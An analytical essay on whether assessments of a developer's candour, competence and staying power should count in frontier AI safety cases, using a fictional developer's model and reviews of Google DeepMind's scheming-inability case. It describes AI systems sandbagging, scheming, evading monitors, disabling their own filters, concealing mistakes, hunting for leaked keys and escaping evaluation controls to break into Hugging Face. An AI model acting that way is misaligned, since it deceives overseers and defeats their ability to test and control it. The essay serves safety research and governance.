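# Should judgments of developer trustworthiness be formal inputs to AI safety cases?

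## What a safety case is and where the developer comes into it

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough to use in a particular setting, together with the evidence for it. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written them for decades, often because regulators require one for a licence. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been adapting the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The developer usually writes the case, and much of the evidence comes from its own tests of the model. Anyone who accepts the conclusion therefore relies on the developer as well as on the tests. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether the case should include an assessment of the developer.

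### The four parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and sketches each part for an imaginary model.

The scope is the range of conditions under which the case holds. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant flags suspected misuse to a staff member. The scope also includes a buffer for a year of progress in prompting and tooling, and for some further training. Once the model's abilities exceed the buffer, the developer must write a new case.

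The objectives define "safe enough". Here the developer must show that the yearly probability of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below 10⁻⁷. That limit corresponds to one such event in ten million years of operation, so nobody could confirm that the model meets it by watching the system run. The developer must instead argue for the objective by breaking it into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence for these claims includes test results, reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave, and forecasts of how later upgrades might change it. The reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe.

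Buhl and colleagues insist that a safety case is about outcomes, so proving that a developer followed every recommended practice doesn't show that the result is safe. But they also list documents on a company's internal governance among the kinds of evidence a case might use, and the British government's AI Security Institute, AISI, expects safety cases to include evidence about "organisation within the AI company". The usual definitions therefore allow facts about the developer as evidence. There is no settled view on how much weight those facts should carry, or whether a bad finding about the company could be enough to reject a case whose test results look good.

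### From nuclear plants to language models

Britain formally introduced the safety case in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, firms mostly demonstrated safety by following design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in that approach, because a firm could obey the rules without asking what might go wrong in its own plant. Barrell (1992), then head of the offshore division of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), traced much of the country's approach to hazards on land to the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974. The offshore approach changed after the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform on 6 July 1988, which killed 167 people. The public inquiry under Lord Cullen made 106 recommendations. The first was that operators should have to submit a safety case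 for each installation, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018). Regulations made in 1992 put the main recommendations into law.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge there is little empirical evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, though most practitioners consider them effective. Critics have long warned that a poor safety case gives false assurance.

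In AI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had written versions of the safety case into their policies by 2024, and in September 2026 OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" for its training runs. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI safety cases are mostly about the moment of deployment. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that passing its final tests is only one part of the argument. If they are right that a safety case should cover a system from design to retirement, more of it will concern what the developer did and less of it the finished model.

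### Evaluations, arguments and safety frameworks

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. How much a result proves depends on the argument around it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the possible arguments into four types and illustrate them with a robber who might steal a diamond:

- **Inability:** the robber is an infant who cannot walk. The model lacks the capability to cause the harm in any realistic setting.
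- **Control:** the robber is in jail. The model might be capable of harm, but monitoring and other restrictions prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** the robber could take the diamond but is firmly law-abiding. The model reliably behaves as its developer intends.
- **Deference:** the owner takes the word of a security manager. A credible AI adviser vouches for the safety of other AI systems.

Most AI safety arguments so far have been inability arguments. Making one starts with a red team, a group assigned to think and act like attackers, which lists the ways users or the model itself could cause the harm. Testing directly whether a model can develop a bioweapon would be dangerous, so the team designs safer proxy tasks, such as answering questions about bioweapon development. The developer then fine-tunes the model, training it further on worked examples, to draw out any ability it has not shown.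 If the model still fails the tasks, the developer must argue that the fine-tuning would have exposed the ability if it existed, that the model will stay incapable for as long as it is in use, and that the red team searched about as well as real attackers would.

Red teaming can produce a reassuring result because the team was careless or because the model sandbagged, meaning that it deliberately underperformed. AISI thinks testing that finds no danger counts as evidence only if there are positive reasons to think the testers were capable and had good incentives. In most AI safety cases, the testers work for the developer.

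Inability arguments also stop working as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A developer in that position has to argue instead that its controls will prevent harm, and those controls work only as long as people at the company maintain them.

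Thresholds of this kind come from a safety framework, a developer's company-wide policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the idea in 2023, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one example. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one setting. A developer can base a safety case on its framework by arguing that the new model falls below every threshold. Buhl and colleagues add that the developer must then also justify the thresholds.

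### What it means to trust a developer

Developer trustworthiness is how far others can rely on a developer to report honestly, do safety work competently and keep safeguards in place under pressure. A developer can have some of these qualities and lack others. Developer trustworthiness is separate from the trustworthiness argument of Clymer and colleagues, which concerns the model's behaviour, because a trustworthy developer can still build a model that misbehaves.

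OpenAI was candid about a gap in its competence on 16 September 2026, when it voluntarily disclosed six incidents in which its models had, among other things, concealed mistakes and searched for leaked access keys. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company said it had lacked security controls good enough to catch such behaviour, and that its models had advanced faster than it predicted.

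Volkswagen is the standard example of a company that was competent but not candid. In 2015 it admitted that it had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and ran the full pollution controls only during them. The software was skilfully engineered, and it made the test results worthless as evidence of how much the cars polluted on the road.

A developer can also show staying power just after its competence has failed. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI models escaped their controls during an evaluation and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of safety. Two weeks is a short test of staying power, and the pause came after public embarrassment, but OpenAI did lose time against its rivals.

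### The question

Readers of a safety case already form a view of whoever wrote it. A regulator who remembers a company's last misleading report will read the next one more sceptically, and the company cannot see or contest that adjustment. A formal input is a part of the case that is stated explicitly, backed by evidence, open to review and able to change the conclusion. For example, a record of how often outsiders reproduced the company's earlier test results would be a formal input if the case included a rule for lowering confidence when the record is poor.

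If judgments of a developer's candour, competence and staying power were formal inputs to AI safety cases, two cases with identical evidence about the model could reach different conclusions because different companies submitted them. That would be a change from current practice, in which checks on frontier AI mostly concern narrow technical claims. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) finds little evidence that these checks extend to company governance or to compliance with safety frameworks.

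### A running example

Northmoor, a fictional developer, wants to sell online access to a model called Tern for one year. Its safety case is meant to show that the release carries no unacceptable risk of Tern helping someone build a biological weapon. Northmoor rests the case on four sub-claims.

| Sub-claim | What Northmoor submits | What the reader takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tests show that Tern lacks the dangerous capability | An evaluation report | The testers were skilled, and the report includes the unwelcome results (competence, candour) |
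| 2. The version deployed is the version tested | Version records and a description of the product | The records are accurate, and staff retest after changes that matter (candour, competence) |
| 3. Monitoring and access limits stay in place | A description of the safeguards on release day | Northmoor will keep them when they become expensive (staying power) |
| 4. Northmoor reports incidents and acts on them | A written procedure | Staff will notice incidents, and managers will disclose them and accept the cost of a remedy (all three) |

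Sub-claim 1 comes closest to being about Tern alone, since another laboratory with enough access could rerun the tests. Without a rerun, the reader has only Northmoor's account of how hard it tried to draw the capability out. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that confirmation bias and conflicted incentives can weaken a safety case written by the developer. This could happen without anyone at Northmoor lying, because a team that expects Tern to lack the capability may stop looking for it early.

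Sub-claim 2 is easy to get wrong. When Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's case that one of its models could not do severe harm by scheming, they could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also the tools, memory and guardrails around it. Tern with a web browser and a long memory may be able to do things that it could not do when tested without them. Software firms also make mistakes between testing and release. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Barrett and colleagues cite this as an example of ordinary controls failing.

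Sub-claim 3 is a promise about the coming year, so no test that Northmoor runs before release can settle it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives an idea of how reliable such a promise is. Under the framework, an internal safety group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject them, with oversight from a board committee. The 2025 version also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If Northmoor had a similar provision, the strength of sub-claim 3 would depend partly on what its competitors did.

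Sub-claim 4 depends on people noticing incidents. OpenAI's new procedure lets any employee flag a suspected incident, and an employee who is overruled can appeal internally to senior leadership. The deadline for publication is six business days for straightforward cases and twelve for those that need a minor investigation, while complex cases take longer. Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the six published incidents to October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, describes all six as behaviour the company observed in the previous six months. If both dates are right, some of that behaviour went unnoticed, and therefore unreported, for months.

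Northmoor also relies on sub-claims 3 and 4 in case sub-claim 1 is wrong. Monitoring should catch a customer who gets dangerous help from Tern, and an incident report should lead to a fix. That protection is weaker than it looks if all of it depends on the same company, because a developer that rushed its tests may well have rushed its monitoring.

There are four main positions on how to deal with this dependence. The first is that a safety case should be about the AI system alone, and that doubts about Northmoor should be addressed with better evidence about Tern. The second is that the case must also cover the developer's organisation, because sub-claims 2 to 4 are largely claims about what Northmoor will do. The third is that regulators should judge developers separately, through licences and company-wide rules, and keep that judgment out of the argument about any one model. The fourth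 is that outside checks should replace trust in the developer, so that nobody has to take Northmoor's word for any of the four sub-claims.

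## The view that a safety case should be about the AI system alone

On this view, a reader who doubts Northmoor should ask for better evidence about Tern. The reader should not mark the safety case down because of who wrote it. The argument for the view has four premises:

1. A safety case makes a claim about an outcome: a particular system, in a particular setting, will not cause unacceptable harm.
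2. Good practice by the developer does not guarantee that outcome.
3. People who distrust the developer can repeat direct tests of the system and may prove the developer wrong.
4. Safety cases exist so that readers don't have to take the maker's word.

If all four are true, a safety case should rest on evidence about the system. A developer with a poor reputation can still make a successful case by producing as much of that evidence as a developer with a good reputation would need.

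### Outcomes and good practice

Buhl and colleagues insist on the first premise, and they apply it to some claims about the product as well as to claims about good practice. For example, "the design follows the safety standards" cannot be the conclusion of a safety case. The developer has to explain why following the standards is a reason to believe that the system is safe enough.

On this view, company-wide matters belong in a separate document, the safety framework. Buhl and colleagues describe three ways a safety case can support a framework, none of which requires the reader to assess the company. A developer can use the case to document that it followed the framework for one model. The case can also let the framework set a goal, such as "the safeguards are sufficient to prevent unacceptable risk", where nobody yet knows enough to write a detailed rule. And writing the case forces the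 developer to defend the framework's assumptions, including its thresholds.

Buhl and colleagues accept governance documents as evidence, so they do not fully separate the two levels, but they ask reviewers to judge each item's relevance and strength. A plan that names who at Northmoor can take Tern offline, and how quickly, would support a specific claim about what happens after an incident. Defenders of the system-only view most want to exclude evidence like a general reputation for care, which would support no specific claim.

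The second premise is true, but it shows only that evidence of good practice cannot settle whether Tern is safe. Test results cannot settle that either, and nobody proposes to leave them out. To justify excluding all evidence about the developer, a defender of this view has to show that this evidence is less reliable than evidence about the system, or easier to abuse.

### McDermid's complaint about process evidence

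Software engineers argued for lower reliability long before frontier AI existed. Software safety standards, such as the aviation standard DO-178B, assign each program a level based on how bad its failure would be. Higher levels require more demanding development and testing methods. If a developer uses the methods for the right level, the assessor accepts that the software is as safe as that level requires.

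In *Software Safety*, John McDermid (2001) asked whether anyone had evidence that risk differs from one level to the next. Without such evidence, an assessor who approves software because of its level is relying on an untested belief about which methods work. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly explain in *Software Safety Arguments* why this belief is hard to test. Investigators struggle to detect software failures in accidents, and companies treat their failure data as commercially sensitive. The required failure rates are also so low that ordinary use reveals little about whether a program meets them.

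McDermid proposed arguing from evidence about the product instead. Weaver and colleagues developed this idea into a framework with three kinds of evidence. The table gives their examples for control software and a possible counterpart for Tern.

| Kind of evidence | Purpose | Control software | Tern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Shows that the software meets a safety requirement | Analysis of the longest time the program can take to respond | Results of tests for bioweapon capability |
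| Backing | Shows that the direct evidence is sound | Records that the analysed program is the delivered one; competence of the staff | Version records; qualifications of the red team |
| Reinforcement | Extends direct evidence that falls short of the requirement | Safety record of systems already in service | Misuse record of similar models already on sale |

Direct evidence matters most in this framework. But Weaver and colleagues also think a developer will normally need backing evidence for every basic claim, and they count staff competence as backing. So even engineers who wanted to move away from process evidence still counted some facts about the developer as supporting evidence.

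That role is probably larger in AI. An analysis of a program's response time can cover every path through the code, so an assessor who has checked the analysis needs to know little about the people who did it. An evaluation only samples what a model can do, and a more skilled tester might get a dangerous answer from Tern where Northmoor's testers got a refusal. The testers' skill is therefore important in interpreting the result. McDermid's complaint still applies to a company that offers good procedures in place of results, but it gives less support to one that offers results and declines to discuss who produced them.

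Safety regulators often ask developers to make risks as low as reasonably practicable, which means adopting every reasonable precaution. McDermid also concluded that this principle raises fundamental difficulties for software, which neither process evidence nor product evidence readily resolves.

### Google DeepMind's scheming case

Google DeepMind published an unusually explicit safety case of the system-only kind in 2025. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues set it out in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. It concerns Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since superseded, and the danger of scheming, meaning that a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. As Barrett and colleagues describe it, the argument has two branches:

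- **What scheming requires.** To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs two abilities. One is stealth, the ability to get around oversight, at the level of the most skilled humans. The other is basic situational awareness, the ability to work out facts about its own deployment and use them.
- **What the model lacks.** Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both abilities.

If H stands for severe harm through scheming, S for sufficient stealth and A for sufficient awareness, the argument runs:

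H → (S and A)
not S, or not A
therefore not H

The conclusion follows if the model lacks even one of the two abilities, so a surprisingly good score for stealth would not defeat the case as long as the model still lacked awareness.

The first branch rests largely on a comparison with employees. The argument is that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to do either.

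The second branch rests on tests, five of which measure stealth. The team compares the model's scores with human scores. In one test, the model works in customer support and can resolve more tickets by breaking the company's rules if an overseer doesn't catch it. In another, it has to find an opportunity for subversion and then remove the traces. In a third, it has to word prohibited content so that an automated monitor misses it.

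Most of the eleven tests of situational awareness give the model a task that its own settings prevent it from finishing. To pass, it has to detect the restriction and change it, for example by turning off a swear-word filter to write an angry email.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), gives results from 50 attempts at the tests. The model never succeeded on eight of the eleven awareness tests. Its best result was 42%, on a test in which it had to give itself access to more tools. The stealth results were less reassuring. Success rates were low on three of the five tests, but the model steered a human's decision undetected about 44% of the time and passed a test called Oversight Pattern about 35% of the time. Both rates were similar to human performance. The argument is structured so that the weak awareness results could support the conclusion by themselves.

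Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for this danger. A model reaches that threshold when, without added safeguards, Google can no longer rule out that the model might significantly undermine human control.

The case illustrates the third premise. Google DeepMind released the tests publicly, so a critic with enough access to the model could rerun them and publish a different answer without needing an opinion about the company's honesty.

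The authors also listed their own reasons for doubt, which safety engineers call defeaters. Several concern the tests:

- The tasks may be too hard or too specific to show whether the model could sabotage real code or research.
- The human scores used for comparison are few and noisy.
- Better tools might have improved the model's performance, or the model might have been sandbagging.

An AI system could also cause severe harm with less stealth than a human employee would need. It can act faster than its overseers, has more opportunities to cause harm, and might be so good at coding that humans cannot follow what it is doing.

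The remaining doubts are about the developer. The authors acknowledge that oversight of AI systems might be weaker than oversight of employees, especially when reviewers face large volumes of AI-written code, and that economic incentives might keep a developer from making it equally strong. If oversight were weaker at Google DeepMind, the stealth half of the argument could fail without any change in Gemini 2.5 Pro, leaving the conclusion to rest on the awareness tests alone. Better stealth tests would not help, because the amount of stealth a model needs depends on how closely people watch it. An argument that seems to be about a model's abilities therefore also assumes something about how a company will behave. The external reviewers criticised the lack of evidence for that assumption.

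### The cyber inability template

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattacks. They leave the results blank because the template does not describe a real model. The reasoning goes from a broad danger to a test score in four steps.

1. **Risk model.** The developer specifies an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical skills but no expertise in security uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
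2. **Proxy tasks.** The safe substitutes for real attacks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a piece of text hidden in a computer system. One set tests finding weaknesses and another tests exploiting them. Experiments with people, or expert estimates, establish how well a "cybersecurity apprentice" would do. That is the next tier of attacker above the non-expert.
3. **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model by itself, with hints from an evaluator, or as an assistant to a human. For the most demanding risk models, testers refine prompts, add tools and fine-tune the model until further effort brings little improvement.
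4. **Result.** If the scores stay below the apprentice's level, the developer concludes that the model cannot turn the non-expert into an apprentice. This kind of attack then adds no unacceptable risk.

A critic can challenge any of these steps with evidence about the model or the tasks. A prompt that lifts the score above the apprentice's level would refute the result. Evidence that capture-the-flag scores do not predict success in real attacks would break the link between the risk model and the proxy tasks. Defenders of the system-only view want a safety case that can be challenged in this way, without judging the developer's character.

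Even so, the template takes the developer into account. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure could lead evaluators to choose tasks the model does badly on, and suggest that outsiders validate the choice. They also accept audits of the company's governance as indirect evidence that testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities.

The third point matters most. The template separates conventional cyberattacks, which developers can list and test for, from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. No test can show that a model is incapable of an unknown attack, so the template relies on the developer to watch for new threats, revise the safety case when one appears and take the model offline in an emergency. Goemans and colleagues concede that developers have strong incentives against shutting a model down or withdrawing it from the market, but they leave the remedy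 to a more comprehensive safety case.

Feakins and colleagues object to the same part of the template on technical grounds. The claim about novel attacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is enough. Such an argument would be hard to write without discussing the developer, because an emergency plan makes a model safer only if the developer would use it.

### Northmoor without a judgment of Northmoor

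The system-only view works best for Northmoor's first sub-claim, that Tern lacks the dangerous capability. A reader who suspects careless testing can ask for the prompts, transcripts and fine-tuning details, or ask another laboratory to repeat the work. A finding that Tern can help with bioweapons would refute the sub-claim no matter how respected Northmoor was. But if Northmoor refuses access, the reader can reject the evidence as insufficient but cannot find out whether the reported results are right.

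It also partly addresses the second sub-claim, that the deployed version is the tested one. An inspector could compare the two versions, or rerun a sample of the tests on the product that customers use. Such checks would have been useful for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google ran its stealth and awareness tests on a preview version labelled 03-25, but its finding that the model was below every threshold covered versions up to 06-17. The finding may well have been correct, but to confirm it for the later version, a reader would have needed new test results or evidence that nothing important had changed.

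The third and fourth sub-claims are harder, because they are promises about Northmoor's conduct over the coming year and no test of Tern can settle them.

Defenders can give a good reply by turning these promises into scope conditions. Northmoor would claim only that Tern is safe while certain safeguards operate, such as staff reviewing every flagged conversation within a day and only verified customers having access. If Northmoor broke a condition, the safety case would lapse and the company would have to withdraw Tern or write a new case. Barrett and colleagues suggest handling Google DeepMind's assumption about oversight this way. The claim would cover only a setting with specified oversight, and the case would not apply if that oversight were missing. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to keep measuring safeguards after release to detect any drop in their success rates.

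Scope conditions replace a forecast about Northmoor with something people can observe. But whoever approves the release still has to decide today, and "safe while the safeguards operate" does not tell them how likely the safeguards are to keep operating. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose that Tern's yearly probability of causing a disaster is 5 × 10⁻⁸ with the safeguards and 10⁻⁵ without them, and that the acceptable limit is 10⁻⁷. If q is the probability that Northmoor goes without the safeguards for the whole year, the overall risk is:

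(1 − q) × 5 × 10⁻⁸ + q × 10⁻⁵

This stays within the limit only if q is no more than about 0.5%. Anyone who approves the release must therefore judge that Northmoor is at least about 99.5% likely to keep its word, even though the scope condition removes that judgment from the safety case.

Quick enforcement could let a decision-maker approve a release by a company that they only moderately trust. If someone notices the lapse and takes Tern offline within a week, the dangerous period shrinks from a year to a week, and q can be as high as about 26% before the risk exceeds the limit. This is an advantage of the system-only view, provided that somebody other than Northmoor can see the lapse and force a withdrawal.

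Outsiders could do this for some of Northmoor's promises. An inspector could open test accounts to see whether the access limits still work, or send suspicious requests to see whether anyone reviews them. The promise to report incidents is harder to check. The safety case could lapse whenever Northmoor conceals an incident, but if the concealment succeeded, nobody outside the company would know that the case had lapsed.

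## The view that a safety case must also cover the developer's organisation

Anyone who approves Tern on condition that Northmoor keeps its safeguards running is relying on a prediction that Northmoor will do so. The second position is that the evidence for this prediction belongs in the safety case, where reviewers can examine it. Its supporters want Northmoor to document how it controls changes to Tern, who can halt a release, and what happens to employees who report problems. They think test results alone cannot justify deploying a system that could cause severe harm.

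Supporters distinguish three kinds of evidence. Product assurance is evidence about the system, such as test results. Process assurance is evidence about how people built, tested and changed it. Organisational assurance is evidence about the institution, including its governance, staff competence, incentives and safety culture. Safety culture means the shared habits and priorities that determine how an organisation treats risk, dissent and bad news.

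### The review of Google DeepMind's case

The most detailed argument for this position that concerns a real AI system is in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. For the paper, six people each spent about a day a week for three months examining Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end, but otherwise the team worked from public documents.

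The team used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, developed with John Rushby. A case passes only if no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Team members first read Google DeepMind's paper separately and noted their concerns. They then worked out how the model might cause harm, weighed the test results and wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case has not established its conclusion. A counter-case need not show that harm will occur.

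Barrett and colleagues found gaps in the safety case's basic definitions. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so they set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. It was also unclear whether the "internal deployment" covered by the safety case meant use by a few research teams or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

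They also thought the tests were weaker evidence than their number suggested. They counted the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests, because nine were variations on one task. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the conclusion. They considered the results moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly at these particular tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the underlying abilities in real use.

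The first counter-case is that the tests cannot support the conclusion, and the second is that Google DeepMind had not justified its reliance on human oversight. The third, "unjustified reliance on product assurance only", concerns the organisation.

Two facts about the review limit what the third counter-case can show. The team applied the standards for a deployment decision, although it could not tell whether Google had used the safety case for one, and some of the gaps would be unremarkable in a research paper. The team also saw only public documents, so it could show that the safety case lacked evidence about Google's organisation, but not that the organisation was badly run. Barrett and colleagues attribute the gaps to the state of the field.

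### What could go wrong after perfect tests

According to the third counter-case, the safety case could fail in four ways even if Tern passes every test and Northmoor reports the results honestly, and any one of the four would undermine confidence in the release.

**Configuration management.** Northmoor could change Tern after testing it. Developers update frontier models continually between major releases, and a test result for one version can't be relied on for the next unless somebody controls the changes and repeats the relevant tests. Barrett and colleagues give the example of the security firm CrowdStrike. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone, although the underlying product had passed validation. Northmoor might make a similar mistake by giving Tern a little extra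 training to stop it refusing harmless chemistry questions. It could address this doubt by supplying its rule for which changes trigger which tests, a log of every change since the last full evaluation, and the new test results. An example of a change that the rule had blocked would be especially persuasive.

**Integrity of the test infrastructure.** The software that runs the tests could be faulty and record a dangerous answer as a refusal. A model that already writes code inside the company might also be able to tamper with that software. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges a similar case, in which models compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI was running the models with reduced safeguards to measure their full abilities. Escaping from a test is different from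 falsifying its result, but a model that can do the first may be able to do the second. Northmoor could respond by having a separate team inspect the test software, feeding the software answers already known to be dangerous, and keeping logs where Tern cannot alter them.

Managers could weaken the safeguards once Tern is on sale, for example if the staff who review flagged conversations cost more than Northmoor expected and a rival has stopped such reviews. They might also let oversight decline unintentionally by gradually handing more of the reviewing to AI. Barrett and colleagues warn that this kind of gradual decline can leave weaknesses for a later, more capable model to exploit. They want governance structures with a defined route for raising concerns and the authority to veto a decision.

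A reader would also want to know whether anyone had used the veto. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is supposed to be able to halt the release of a model. Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the escape OpenAI disclosed on 21 July the most significant test of this arrangement so far. Evidence of how a committee behaved in such a test could change an approver's estimate of how likely Northmoor is to keep its safeguards. But it could hardly justify the 99.5% confidence that the invented example required, because no company has been through enough comparable episodes.

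Barrett and colleagues want evidence of a developer's safety culture and competence, including qualified safety staff, blame-free reporting and lessons learned from incidents. An analyst at Northmoor might lack the training to spot a suspicious pattern in Tern's conversations, or might spot it and say nothing because the last person who delayed a product lost a promotion. Northmoor could supply its requirements for safety jobs, its reports of near misses and the changes it made afterwards. Reviewers could also interview staff without their managers present. A separate problem is whether anyone can measure safety culture well enough to predict accidents.

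Google DeepMind warned in its paper that its human comparison scores "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". In the counter-case, these are flaws that a proper competence process would have caught. But publishing these warnings also shows the candour that a good safety culture is meant to produce, so the same evidence could support the opposite conclusion. If reviewers count every admission against a developer's culture, developers will admit less.

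Barrett and colleagues call the four routes independent, which probably understates how closely they are connected. Suppose that each has an invented 5% chance of failing. If the failures really were independent, the chance that all four parts of the organisation work would be:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

Even with perfect test results, there would then be about a 19% chance that at least one of the assumptions behind them was broken. In practice, the failures are likely to be linked, since a company that punishes bad news is also likely to neglect its change records. If all four parts always worked or failed together, the chance that they all work would rise to 95%. But in the other 5% of cases, the tests would be misleading and the company would also have lost the governance and reporting that should reveal the mistake.

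### Precedents in aviation and cars

Barrett and colleagues argue that product testing alone is never enough in aviation, car making, nuclear power or medical devices. Aviation and car-making standards set requirements for organisations, but they differ in how closely they connect those requirements to a particular product's safety case.

Annex 19 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, a standard of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), requires airlines, aircraft manufacturers and other aviation bodies to run a safety management system with four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Among other things, each organisation must name an executive accountable for safety, look for hazards, monitor its own performance, manage the risks of change and train its staff. These duties belong to the organisation as a whole, and regulators certify each aircraft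 design separately. Annex 19 therefore supports the claim that organisations matter, but it is at least as good a precedent for licensing companies as for putting organisational evidence into every safety case.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, connects the safety case more closely to the developer's organisation. A manufacturer must maintain a safety culture, manage the competence of its staff and show that it can rely on the software tools used in development. The standard gives examples of good and poor culture; in a poor one, cost and schedule routinely take priority over safety. For the most safety-critical systems, the assessor must be independent of the department that makes the product and authorises its release.

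The closest precedent is UL 4600, an American standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, first published in 2020. It requires a safety case that addresses safety culture as well as technology. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which measure whether the claims in the case still hold after the vehicles go into service.

In *Process and Product Certification Arguments* (2006), Ibrahim Habli and Tim Kelly explained why a safety case based on product evidence also needs some information about the developer's organisation. If readers doubt how a team obtained a test result, they will doubt the result too. Habli and Kelly wanted the safety case to argue explicitly that the process behind the evidence was trustworthy, because if it only stated that the team had followed a standard, readers would have to assume that the process was trustworthy.

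Philip Koopman and Michael Wagner gave safety culture a larger role in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020). Their starting point is that a company cannot collect enough driving data before launch to be confident that its cars are safe. A rough calculation shows the size of the problem. American roads have about one death per 100 million miles driven. If a self-driving car had fatal crashes at that rate, the probability of completing n miles without one would be about e^(−n/100,000,000). To conclude with 95% confidence that the car is no worse, the company has to drive far enough for this probability to fall to 5%:

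n = −ln(0.05) × 100,000,000 ≈ 300 million miles

It would have to drive that distance without a single fatal crash, and a major software change could make the earlier miles irrelevant.

Koopman and Wagner would let a company launch self-driving cars with less data if other evidence gave a reasonable expectation of safety. They look for a practicable amount of testing, rigorous engineering, a strong safety culture and a commitment to learn from the cars in service. Because the company launches with less certainty, it accepts stricter monitoring afterwards. Safety culture counts towards the decision because monitoring is useful only if the company will act on bad news, for instance by taking its cars off the road.

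Northmoor also has too little data, since nobody could confirm a limit of 10⁻⁷ a year by observation. But the bargain that Koopman and Wagner propose suits cars better than it suits Tern. Cars have minor collisions and near misses, which can reveal a fault before it kills many people. A model might help someone build a biological weapon without any earlier warning, and that first serious failure could kill thousands. Northmoor could treat blocked attempts at misuse as near misses, but it would learn only about the kinds of misuse it already knew how to detect.

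### Safety engineers on frontier AI

Habli has since co-authored two papers from the University of York that apply these ideas to AI. In the first, Feakins and colleagues criticise earlier work by Hilton and colleagues for implying that arguments about an organisation and its training culture are relevant only to systems with low capabilities. They suggest the opposite may be true, because a highly capable and opaque system is more likely to need a safe organisation around it.

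Feakins and colleagues seem to be right about this. A careless developer can do little to make a model dangerous if it is too weak to help with a weapon, but the safety of a model that can help depends on people maintaining the controls.

Feakins and colleagues also recommend practices that would leave useful evidence about the developer. One is keeping a hazard log, which records what could go wrong and what the company is doing about it. Another is naming a risk owner, who decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A later reviewer could compare these records with what happened. The paper's sample safety case deals with two hazards, weapons capability and deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. The case describes the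 developer's conduct as part of explaining how it controlled a particular hazard, and needs no general verdict on the company's character.

The second paper, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), proposes a safety case with a broader scope than the first but discusses the developer less. Its "balanced, integrated and grounded" case links four arguments, which cover ethical trade-offs, the wider system that uses the AI, any models trained for a specific purpose, and any general-purpose models. "Grounded" means tied to established safety practice, including a just safety culture, in which people can report honest mistakes without fear of unfair blame.

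Habli and colleagues also describe how culture can defeat a technical safeguard. A hospital or company may rely on a person to catch the AI's errors, but that person cannot do so if staff feel unable to disagree with the AI. This example is mostly about the organisation that uses the AI, and none of the four arguments is devoted to the organisation that built it. The BIG argument therefore strongly supports looking beyond the model, but gives weaker support for assessing its developer.

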